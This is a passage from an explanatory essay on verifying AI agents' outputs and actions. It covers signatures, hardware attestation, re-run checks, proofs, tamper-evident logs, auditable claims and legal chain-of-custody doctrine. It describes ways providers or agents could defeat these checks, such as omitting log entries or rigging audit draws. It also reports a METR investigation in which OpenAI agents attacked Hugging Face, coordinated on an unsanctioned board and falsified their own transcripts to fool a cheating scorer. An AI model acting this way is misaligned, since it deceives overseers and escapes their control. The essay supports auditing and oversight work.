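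The director must also know that the public key belongs to the provider. Normally a certificate authority signs a statement confirming this, and a better-known authority vouches for the first, much like the chain of officials for foreign documents. The Government Publishing Office uses such signatures on official publications. Its signature on the Federal Rules of Evidence, from January 2023, attests that nobody has altered the document since the office released it.

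A chain of this kind is only as secure as its least secure member. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves hundreds of certificates for websites including Google's. Browsers accepted the certificates because they were technically valid. Someone who stole the provider's secret key could sign a false finance report in the same way.

Even if every key is secure, the signature proves only that the provider signed this file. Anyone checking the file must still take the provider's word that M wrote it, because a provider that quietly switched customers to a cheaper model could sign that model's output just as easily. The company also has to keep the signed original, because the signature will no longer match if the company's software reformats the report after it leaves M.

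### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, which follow a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), record legitimate changes to a file. The tool that creates the file attaches a signed statement that identifies the tool and gives the creation time and the content's hash. Each later tool that supports the standard can add its own signed statement, describing its edits and pointing back to the earlier statements. The director could then see that M drafted the report on the 30th and that someone changed a table in a spreadsheet program the next morning. This again requires computing a few hashes and signatures, plus storing some extra metadata in the file.

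In return, the director has to trust every tool in the history. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its credentials service after a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. The more common failure is that credentials disappear. Taking a screenshot or pasting a paragraph into an email drops them, and many websites strip them on upload. Since most genuine files never had credentials, their absence is only weak evidence that a file is fake.

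Some AI companies therefore also use watermarks, hidden patterns in the content itself that can survive the loss of metadata. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's Shira Anderson expects watermarking to improve but never become completely reliable. Credentials are useful for recording honest edits to a payment report, but they give little protection against an employee who deletes them unless the director refuses any report without them.

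### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can report what software they are running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. When the provider loads M into a protected area of memory, the chip computes a hash of the program and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The director's software sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together, so the provider cannot replay an old answer. The director's software then checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one published for M. To link this check to the report, the program creates a signing key inside the protected area, has the chip certify it, and signs the report with that key.

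This detects an undisclosed switch to a cheaper model, since different weights have a different hash. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chips, the slowdown was below 7% for most language-model queries. But the director now has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device built for under $1,000 and placed between processor and memory to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel server chips. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about which model ran.

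The attack requires physical access to the machine. An outside hacker usually lacks this access, but the provider has it, and the attestation was meant to establish the provider's honesty. Attestation from a machine in a third party's data centre is considerably stronger evidence.

### Running the computation again

An overseer can re-run some of a provider's work instead of trusting the provider's hardware. Such checks are needed even when everyone is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving the Kimi K2 model matched its reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of how it used software tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded output for weeks before anyone found it.

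Comparing two answers won't work, because they can differ even when nobody has cheated. In one experiment, a model set to always choose its most likely next word gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. Computers round off as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and the answers then diverge.

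*DiFR* gets round this by comparing the choices one at a time. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every possible token, the software adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. If the provider and the verifier share the seed that generates the noise, they add the same noise. The verifier feeds the provider's whole answer through its own copy of the model and calculates, at each position:

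**divergence = total for the verifier's preferred token − total for the provider's token**

The gap is zero when the two agree, which happened for more than 98% of tokens, and usually small when they disagree because of rounding. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what trusted runs produce. Within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the method distinguished a model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4-bit precision, a common way to save money. Only the verifier does extra work, but processing a finished text is typically three to five times as fast as generating one.

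The verifier needs M's weights. Anyone can download them if M is an open model, but if M is proprietary, the director must rely on an auditor to whom the provider has given access. Mixed hardware also makes changes harder to detect. When honest runs came from two types of chip, the method had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of one model's word choice. The method is also poor at detecting small edits. Karvonen and colleagues note that single tokens rarely carry enough signal, so an altered digit in a payment could go undetected when the scores are averaged. A signature would catch the altered digit but miss the compressed model, so there is good reason to use both.

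In a related technique, the provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. With as few as two tokens, this technique can detect that the model has been compressed to 4 bits. However, the fingerprints show that the model processed the text, not whether the model generated it, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the real model and send valid fingerprints.

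Other researchers try to make the runs identical. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that drafts tokens quickly, replays them in batches of fixed shape so that the additions happen in a consistent order, and releases only the tokens that match. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the hardware and software so that every honest re-run should produce exactly the same bits. A dispute can then be settled by checking whether two files are equal. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works only when everyone uses the same device and software, and that real providers often don't.

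### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof would let the director check that M produced the report without seeing M's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then writes the model's calculation as a very large system of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this report. The director's software checks the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights. The director still has to trust the mathematics, the software that translates M into equations and, in many proof systems, whoever generated the starting parameters.

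Proofs for whole models still take too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a 2,000-token report would take 61 days to prove.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only part of the work. The provider divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the numbers passing between them. A random draw, made only after that commitment, selects which chunks to prove. The provider must always prove the first and last chunks, which link the calculation to the prompt and the answer. For Llama-2-70B, a model ten times the size of the one above, the calculation had 163 chunks. Proving five of them took 21 minutes on a machine with two terabytes of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

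This gives modest assurance. The draw picked three of the 161 middle chunks, so a provider who falsified one of the 161 had a 1.9% chance of being caught. Drawing 20 would raise that to 12.4%. At three chunks per audit, it would take 160 separate audits to reach a 95% chance of catching a provider who kept falsifying the same chunk.

A dishonest provider can manipulate the draw if its own commitments determine the result. It can fake a chunk, see whether the draw selects it, and start over if it does. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. At that speed, even a draw that caught fakes 999 times in 1,000 would delay the provider by only about 12.5 seconds. The remedy is for someone else to supply the random number after the provider has registered its commitments.

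The system's proofs also cover only a simplified version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic. In tests, this version's top-ranked next token matched the ordinary model's about 85% of the time, so a valid proof does not show that the advertised model would have given the same answer. Lim and Yong also do not claim that their proofs hide the weights. For a monthly finance report, a signature and an occasional re-run by an auditor are still a better choice than these proofs.

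### What the signer stands to lose

All of these methods leave the overseer relying on somebody: a provider, a chip maker, an auditor. Courts rely on people too, and a simple calculation shows when that is reasonable. Suppose a signer gains g from a false statement and, if caught, loses L and does not keep the gain. If the chance of being caught is p, lying earns (1 − p) × g − p × L on average. That is zero or less when:

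**p ≥ g / (g + L)**

With g = 1, auditing 10% of statements is enough if L = 9, and 1% is enough if L = 99. These figures assume that auditing a lie always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the overseer needs twice as many audits.

The formula helps explain Rule 902. A custodian who signs a declaration under Rule 902(11) typically does so under penalty of perjury, so L includes prison and the end of a career. Courts can therefore accept thousands of these declarations while testing very few. The formula also helps explain the Nevada defenders' objection to tribal seals, because closed records and immunity from subpoenas reduce p, and gaps in who can prosecute reduce L.

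Perjury law punishes only statements the signer knows to be false, so an employee who signs 1,000 of the agent's reports unread risks little, and the signatures add little assurance. A company can fix this by making the certificate specific, as the 2017 notes require. The engineer who ran the month-end job might certify, "I compared the hash of this report with the one in the provider's log at 09:10 on 1 December, and they matched." An engineer who had not made the comparison would have to lie knowingly to sign that statement, and a colleague could check it against the log.

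M has no equivalent of L, because nobody can jail it, sue it or take its savings. With L = 0 the formula gives p = 1, so the overseer must check everything. If M ends its report with "I certify that these figures are accurate", the sentence adds no assurance beyond what the director already knew about M. Developers can penalise false statements during training, which may make a model more honest. That is a reason to trust the model's record, which the director would still have to measure, but the model still has nothing to lose if this particular report is false.

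When the provider signs M's output with its own key, it puts its reputation at stake, much as a food company does when it labels a product. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of cheating. A provider that compressed the model for every customer would risk exposure from any competent re-run of a few hundred tokens, and could lose much of its business. One that altered a single report would face only the chance that an auditor picked that report. Contracts often weaken the deterrent further by capping damages at the fees paid. If the company paid $20 for the month-end run and the provider saved $10 by substituting a cheaper model, the contract alone would deter the switch only if auditors caught at least one in three such switches.

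A deposit is another way to create an L. What *EigenAI* calls cryptoeconomic verification combines re-running the computation with financial stakes, so an operator whose output fails the comparison can lose money. If a false report could divert $50,000 and auditors re-run 1% of reports, the deposit would have to be $4.95 million. At the 1.9% detection rate for one falsified chunk in *Seal, Then Sample*, it would still be about $2.6 million. Re-running 10% of reports reduces it to $450,000. Most companies will find it easier to pay for more audits than to find a provider willing to lock up millions.

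## Chain of custody for what AI agents do

A valid signature on the finance report supports claim (a), that the report came unaltered from model M, but not claim (b), that a person approved every large payment beforehand. Claim (b) is about what the agent and the company's managers did before M wrote the report. To check it, the director needs records of those events and some reason to believe that nobody changed the records or left anything out. Courts need similar assurance about drugs and blood samples, which many people handle before trial. They get it from a chain of custody, the record of who held or could change an item from its creation to its use as evidence.

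### What a chain of custody proves

In December 1980 the US Coast Guard found marijuana aboard a disabled fishing trawler, the *Don Frank*, and salvaged about 240 bales. Edmundo Howard-Arias, one of the crew, appealed his conviction partly because an agent who had transported the bales never testified. In *U.S. v. Howard-Arias* (1982), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected the argument. It treated the chain of custody as a form of authentication, so the government had to show that the marijuana in court was the marijuana from the trawler. The judges asked whether it was improbable that anyone had swapped or tampered with it. A chemist's test, rather than the chain of custody, proved that the bales contained marijuana. The chain connected the test result to the trawler.

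Many exhibits need no such chain. *Real Evidence*, a guide to North Carolina law from the UNC School of Government, explains that a party can skip it if the item has unique features. A detailed chain is necessary only when the item is hard to identify or easy to alter and there is reason to believe that someone may have altered it. An officer can recognise a pistol by its serial number but may not be able to tell one bag of white powder from another. For a seized hard drive, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* suggests introducing the drive through its serial number or custody testimony, then using a hash to show that a copy of the data matches it. Rule 902(14) now lets a party certify that match in writing.

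An agent's log is more like the powder than the pistol, because its lines all look alike and anyone who can write to the file can change one in seconds without leaving a trace.

### Why courts tolerate gaps

A missing link usually affects an exhibit's weight (how much the jury should believe it), not its admissibility (whether the jury may see it). The best-known statement of this rule is a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), which gave defendants the right to cross-examine the analysts who certify that a substance is cocaine. The dissenting justices feared that everyone who had handled a sample would now have to testify. The majority answered that prosecutors may choose which links are important enough to prove, but their witnesses must appear in person if the defendant objects. Giannelli (1983), in *Chain of Custody and the Handling of Real Evidence*,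 had likewise concluded that items that are not readily identifiable need testimony from at least the major links. In many forensic cases, North Carolina does not require even those witnesses to testify. Signed statements from each person in the chain about handing the item on are enough if the defendant gets notice and does not object.

In *United States v. Miller* (1993), the prosecution could not say clearly where a matchbox of crack cocaine had been for the four weeks after the arrest. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit still allowed it as evidence, because a detective had sealed and initialled the envelope, the next officer received it sealed, and courts presume that officials have kept evidence intact unless there are signs of tampering or bad faith.

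Some prosecutions have failed because of gaps in the chain of custody. In *United States v. Lane* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described a 1947 drink-driving case, *Novak*, in which an officer labelled a bottle of the driver's urine and a chemist tested a bottle with the driver's name on it. The conviction was overturned because nobody identified the two as the same bottle. In *Lane*, the court required only a "reasonable probability" that nobody had confused or adulterated the drugs, and according to *United States v. Fairnot* it has since "retreated" from requiring an unbroken chain.

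In *People v. Baez* (2024), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals disagreed about how far this tolerance should go. An officer put a torn bag of cocaine into a latex glove, put the glove in an envelope and left it on a police station desk overnight. The criminal complaint listed more than four ounces, over 20 times what the laboratory found. The majority upheld the conviction because the next officer found the envelope in the right place with the glove inside, and because the defence had questioned that officer about his paperwork. Judge Rivera, dissenting, wrote that judges abandon their duty to keep unreliable evidence out when they treat a broken chain as a question of how much weight to give the evidence.

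Tolerating gaps is reasonable when officials have earned the presumption in *Miller* and witnesses can explain what happened on either side of the gap. But these cases all concern physical exhibits. With an agent's log, nobody yet has grounds to presume that the agent recorded its actions faithfully, and the director has no one to question about a missing entry. It is safer for the director to send any payment that falls in a gap for a full check.

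### A log that exposes edits

Software can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes show. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Manager approves $12,000 to Supplier A | none | 3f9a |
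| 2 | 09:05 Agent pays $42,000 to Supplier A | 3f9a | c21d |
| 3 | 09:20 Agent pays $900 to Supplier B | c21d | 77e0 |

Suppose someone tries to hide the overpayment by changing the approval in entry 1 to $42,000. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, b804, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3f9a, so a program that checks the chain will find the mismatch at once.

A careful forger would also update the later entries. Writing b804 into entry 2 changes that entry's hash, and correcting entry 3 to match changes the last hash from 77e0 to, say, 1d56, which makes the chain consistent again. If the forger controls the signing key, signing each entry does not reveal the change. A checkpoint does, because an outside party, such as the company's auditor, keeps a copy of the last hash. An auditor who noted 77e0 that morning will see that the rewritten chain does not match. *Verifiable AI Provenance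 (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in August, would have required a checkpoint every day at its middle level of assurance and every hour at its highest. Anyone with the keys could still rewrite, undetected, whatever was logged since the last checkpoint.

Suppose that at 09:10 the agent also paid $60,000 to Supplier C without approval and did not log the payment. The table would look the same. Entry 3 would still contain the hash of entry 2, and the auditor's copy of 77e0 would still match. Deleting an entry breaks the chain, but an unrecorded event was never included in any hash, so an unaltered log can still be incomplete.

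Yamakawa's draft tries to close this gap with what it calls a completeness invariant, which requires every logged attempt to have exactly one logged outcome. The draft describes this as "guaranteeing no selective logging", which is too strong. The rule catches an agent that logs an attempted payment without its result, but not one that logs neither.

### Did a person approve every payment?

Before opening any log, the director should decide what would prove claim (b). Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, take this idea from financial auditing. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four elements in advance and an auditor can obtain the records. For claim (b), the four might be:

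- **Policy and version:** under version 2 of the payments policy, every payment above $10,000 must fall within an approval that names the payee and the amount, and a manager must have given that approval before the payment.
- **Actions and period:** all payments above $10,000 that the agent made in November.
- **Records and their writers:** the agent's log, the approval system's log and the bank's statement.
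- **Decision rule:** how the records lead to a verdict.

The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one payment broke the policy. A missing approval establishes a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the period. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every payment and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

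Zhao and colleagues prove that some records can never support such a claim. For example, the records could be identical whether a manager approved every large payment in November or the agent also made one without approval and didn't log it. Any rule that uses only those records must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

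The paper derives three conditions from this argument:

1. **Coverage.** Something must rule out unrecorded actions, typically a record that the agent does not write.
2. **Authorization.** An independent record must tie the approval to the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as payee and amount. Otherwise a manager's "yes" to $12,000 could pass as approval for $42,000.
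3. **Completeness apart from integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints on the agent's own entries cannot make up for missing ones.

On the third condition, Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

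Payments easily meet the coverage condition because the bank already records every one and the agent cannot edit the bank's statement. Many other agent actions, such as reading a confidential file, may leave no outside record unless the company sets one up.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an email agent at a fictional firm. They made up the records for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The paper narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under the policy, each of these emails must be covered by a grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues after a signed-in person approves the recipient and the attachment. The three records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must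 pass through. The paper considers the case under five different states of the evidence.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The auditor cannot decide the claim about March, because the configuration does not record what the agent sent. State B adds the records for one email. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and attachment hash match in all three logs. That email complied, but every other email would need the same match before the auditor could call the claim supported.

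In state C, an email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that someone clicked in its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant. This one email contradicts the claim. In state D, the agent's entry for another email records no grant, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for that email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing. In state E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check but lists three emails, while the gateway lists four. The fourth has no grant, but a person might have sent it from the same account, so the verdict is undecidable.

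State C is relevant to the manager's excuse that the agent invented an approval. A confirmation in the agent's own log cannot refute that excuse, but a separate system's record of the manager signing in and approving that payee and amount is strong evidence against it. No record shows whether the manager understood what the approval covered. Managers can also approve payments in batches, since a single approval that lists the payments is still checkable.

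The paper's decision rule is strict, because a single undecidable payment means the whole month can't be counted as supported. The director can soften this by accepting the payments that match and fully checking the rest. A court would probably treat the lost hour in state D as a question of how much weight the evidence deserves. Ordinary auditors use sampling and ignore immaterial errors, but the paper doesn't consider either practice.

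### When a log can answer the question

A complete and unaltered log may still lack information the director needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no legal question about specific events. The record must show each event's legal category (Janssen calls this typing) and contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time or where each piece of data came from.

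Janssen applies this to a bare log that lists each action, its time and whether the system permitted it. Such a log cannot show whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human was able to intervene, whether an information barrier held, or whether delegated authority was valid when an agent used it. For example, one agent might read confidential deal documents while another sends messages to a trading desk, both with the company's permission. The information barrier was breached if a message drew on the documents, but the log does not record whether it did.

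For claim (b), the director needs both an entry reading "user 14 approved payment 71 at 09:00" and evidence that user 14 was a manager with authority over that amount, which nobody had revoked by 09:00. A staff list from another system could supply this evidence, since the criterion accepts any equivalent form.

The criterion is close to true by definition, because nobody can use a record to settle a question that depends on facts the record omits. Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if companies' records already contained this information, and plans to test it by giving three panels of experts different versions of the same records. The report contains no results yet. It presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a well-labelled record may still be false or incomplete.

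*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) starts from individual mechanisms, such as a hash or a recorded approval, and lists the claims each one supports, the assumptions it depends on and the questions it leaves open. For example, hashing an approval record and lodging the hash with an outside service supports the claim that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but does not show that the approval was valid. The model is conceptual, and Brömme does not test it on a real system.

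Its most practical part is a measure of missing records:

**coverage = expected events with a validated record ÷ expected events**

The number of expected events must come from somewhere other than the log under test. Suppose the bank statement shows 40 payments above $10,000, so the director expects 40 approvals. If the approval system holds only 38, coverage is 95%, and the other two payments need full checks at $40 each, or $80 in total. If the director instead counted expected approvals from the agent's log, and the log omitted those two payments, coverage would appear to be 100%. Even if coverage measured against the bank statement is 100%, the agent might have paid someone from an account the director doesn't know about.

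Legal duties to keep logs will not fill these gaps by themselves. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues report that it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 may never help the finance director. Where the article applies, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Janssen adds that its text does not explicitly require logs to include legal categories or relations, and finds a stronger basis for such a requirement in Article 14, on human oversight.

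Technical standards have a similar gap. A September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Yet Zhao and colleagues found that the draft's minimum audit fields omit arguments such as the recipient. If a payment log contained only those fields, a reader could not tell whom the agent paid, and so could not decide claim (b) without another record that identified the payee.

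### Deleted chats and altered transcripts

The New York Times is suing Microsoft and OpenAI for using its articles to train language models. ChatGPT's past conversations are potential evidence, and OpenAI had kept many billions of them but not all. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang noted that the volume of deleted conversations appeared to be significant. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court refused days later to reconsider or narrow the order.

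MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that the judge wanted to learn whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. No one can determine that from the billions of surviving chats. If 1% of the surviving chats and 5% of the deleted ones reproduced articles, counting every surviving chat would still give 1%. A hash chain over the surviving chats would not help either, because it would verify no matter what the deleted chats had contained.

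The duty to keep new logs lasted less than five months. In October 2025 the parties agreed to end it, in the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to routinely keep chats that users deleted from 26 September onwards. It still had to keep future output from certain agreed accounts and the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists the suit among disputes over log retention, and describes a trap in which a party must justify its request for evidence using information that only the other side holds. Deletion makes the trap worse, because afterwards neither side can show what the chats contained.

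METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had far better access when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned to coordinate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI supplied the records. After the investigators pointed out that the set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI provided a fuller one for the last visit.

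Even so, the records missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the agents had also used other, less important message boards. METR had to reconstruct the timestamps on its charts, so they may contain small errors. It could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Its remit did not include a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or checking the claims in OpenAI's separate report on the incident.

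The agents had also tampered with their own records. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. One method made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though it may have missed others.

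This undermines the assumption in Zhao and colleagues' proofs that an agent may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. Their results about what cannot support a claim still hold, because an agent that also invents entries has more ways to hide a violation. But the contradiction in state C relies partly on the agent's own entry to show that it sent the email, which is weaker evidence if agents can falsify entries. A hash chain over the July transcripts would have preserved the false commands as the agents left them. To catch such changes reliably, OpenAI would have needed a separate log of the commands each machine ran, stored where the agents could not write to it.

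## Claims that come with a proof a machine can check

Claim (c) is that the payment schedule meets all constraints and no cheaper schedule exists. The agent can support a claim like this with a checkable proof, which is data that a simple program can use to confirm the claim, so that no one has to trust whoever produced the data. Even a complete log of the agent's month would not settle the claim, because it would include only the schedules the agent considered.

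### Proving that nothing better exists

Suppose the company earns the same discount on every $1,000 it pays early to either of two suppliers. It pays x thousand to one and y thousand to the other, and wants x + y to be as large as possible. Neither amount can be negative, and limits on cash and staff time require that:

**x + 2y ≤ 4**

**3x + y ≤ 6**

The agent answers x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, for a total of 2.8. Substituting these numbers shows that the answer obeys both limits, since 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 and 4.8 + 1.2 = 6. To prove that no other answer is better, the agent supplies two more numbers, 0.4 and 0.2. The checker multiplies the cash limit by 0.4 and the staff limit by 0.2, then adds them:

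**0.4(x + 2y) + 0.2(3x + y) ≤ 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 6**

The left side simplifies to x + y and the right side to 2.8, so no permitted pair can total more than 2.8. The checker confirmed this with a few multiplications and no search.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a linear program because its goal and limits use only sums of fixed multiples of the variables. Whenever a linear program has a best answer, there are multipliers that prove it is the best, and standard software finds them along with the answer.

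The payment schedule is harder because the agent pays each invoice in full on a single day, and all-or-nothing choices remove that guarantee. The multipliers still give a floor on the cost. If the floor is $41,200 and the agent's schedule costs $41,350, a perfect schedule would save at most $150, and most directors would accept that. To close the gap, the software can split the problem into cases, such as paying invoice 7 before the 10th and paying it on or after the 10th, and supply multipliers for each case. The number of cases can grow enormously. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek needed 200 terabytes for a proof by cases that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be coloured in a certain way.

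### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate that a much simpler program can use to confirm the answer. For example, an algorithm that finds the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 would return 6 together with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no number larger than 6 can divide both.

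A yes-or-no question needs a certificate for each answer. Suppose the company wants to split its auditors into two teams so that no two people who share a client are on the same team. If a split exists, the algorithm lists the teams. If not, it might report that Ann shares a client with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Two of these three must be on the same team, so no split works.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made wide use of such algorithms in LEDA, their software library, after one of its programs wrongly reported that nobody could draw a certain network without crossing lines. A certifying program with a bug like that can still produce a wrong answer, but its certificate will not pass the checker. The user loses some time when a check fails or rejects a correct answer, but does not accept a wrong one.

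In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula applied the idea to software from strangers in a paper called *Proof-Carrying Code*. The computer that will run the program, the host, publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may use only their own memory. The host then analyses the program and derives a formula that can be proved only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier must attach a proof of that formula, which a small checker on the host confirms before the program runs. Finding the proof is the hard part, but the supplier does it only once for all hosts with the same policy. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the host will normally derive a different formula and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

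The finance director could likewise ask an agent that writes a payment script for a machine-checkable proof that the script follows a policy, such as never sending a payee more than the approved amount. The proof would cover every payment the script could make, but it would not show that the payee had earned the money.

### Freivalds' test

For some calculations, a random test can replace the attached proof. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products in 1977. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the agent claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, calculates B × r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that product with C × r. If C is correct, the two always agree.

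Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then B × r is (11, 15), and multiplying that by A gives (41, 93). C × r is (41, 94), so the test exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because the 0 cancels the column that contains the error. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

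Each round passes a false product with probability at most 1/2. A false product has at least one wrong entry in C. If every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry, switching that number between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two sides in that row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Twenty independent rounds all pass a false product with probability at most 1/2^20, which is under one in a million.

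Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A round of the test takes about 3 million, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many, and that percentage falls as the matrices get larger. The agent must commit to C before it learns r, or it could choose errors that the test would not detect.

Not all random checks work this well. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) mention Freivalds' test but work through a simpler case, where an organiser checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, the organiser has a 0.5% chance of finding the violation. Freivalds' test does better because each round includes about half the columns of C in a single comparison.

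### Proof assistants

Each of these methods suits one kind of problem, but a proof assistant can check proofs of almost anything that mathematicians can state precisely. Its user writes a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the assistant most popular with mathematicians, turns every proof into a long series of small steps. A typical step derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

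A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls it the trusted component that all proofs must pass. The tools and AI models that suggest steps don't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules. It applies the same rules throughout a proof, no matter who wrote it. Cunningham expects credentials to matter less as a result, since someone with no qualifications who makes a breakthrough in mathematics can now verify it.

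Until recently, the drawback of formal proofs was the labour of writing them. Hales, who led the project to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, estimates that its 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

Checking a proof of that size takes a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls running out of memory while checking the Fermat proof, until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Buzzard had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

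### What people inspected in the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Nobody could have refereed a text that long, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's code the day after its release.

Outsiders could repeat the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks that he ran on University of Waterloo servers with Claude Code. He compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms behind the main theorems, replayed every file through Lean's kernel, and checked the 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on with nanoda, a second, independently written kernel. All four checks had finished without errors by 21 November.

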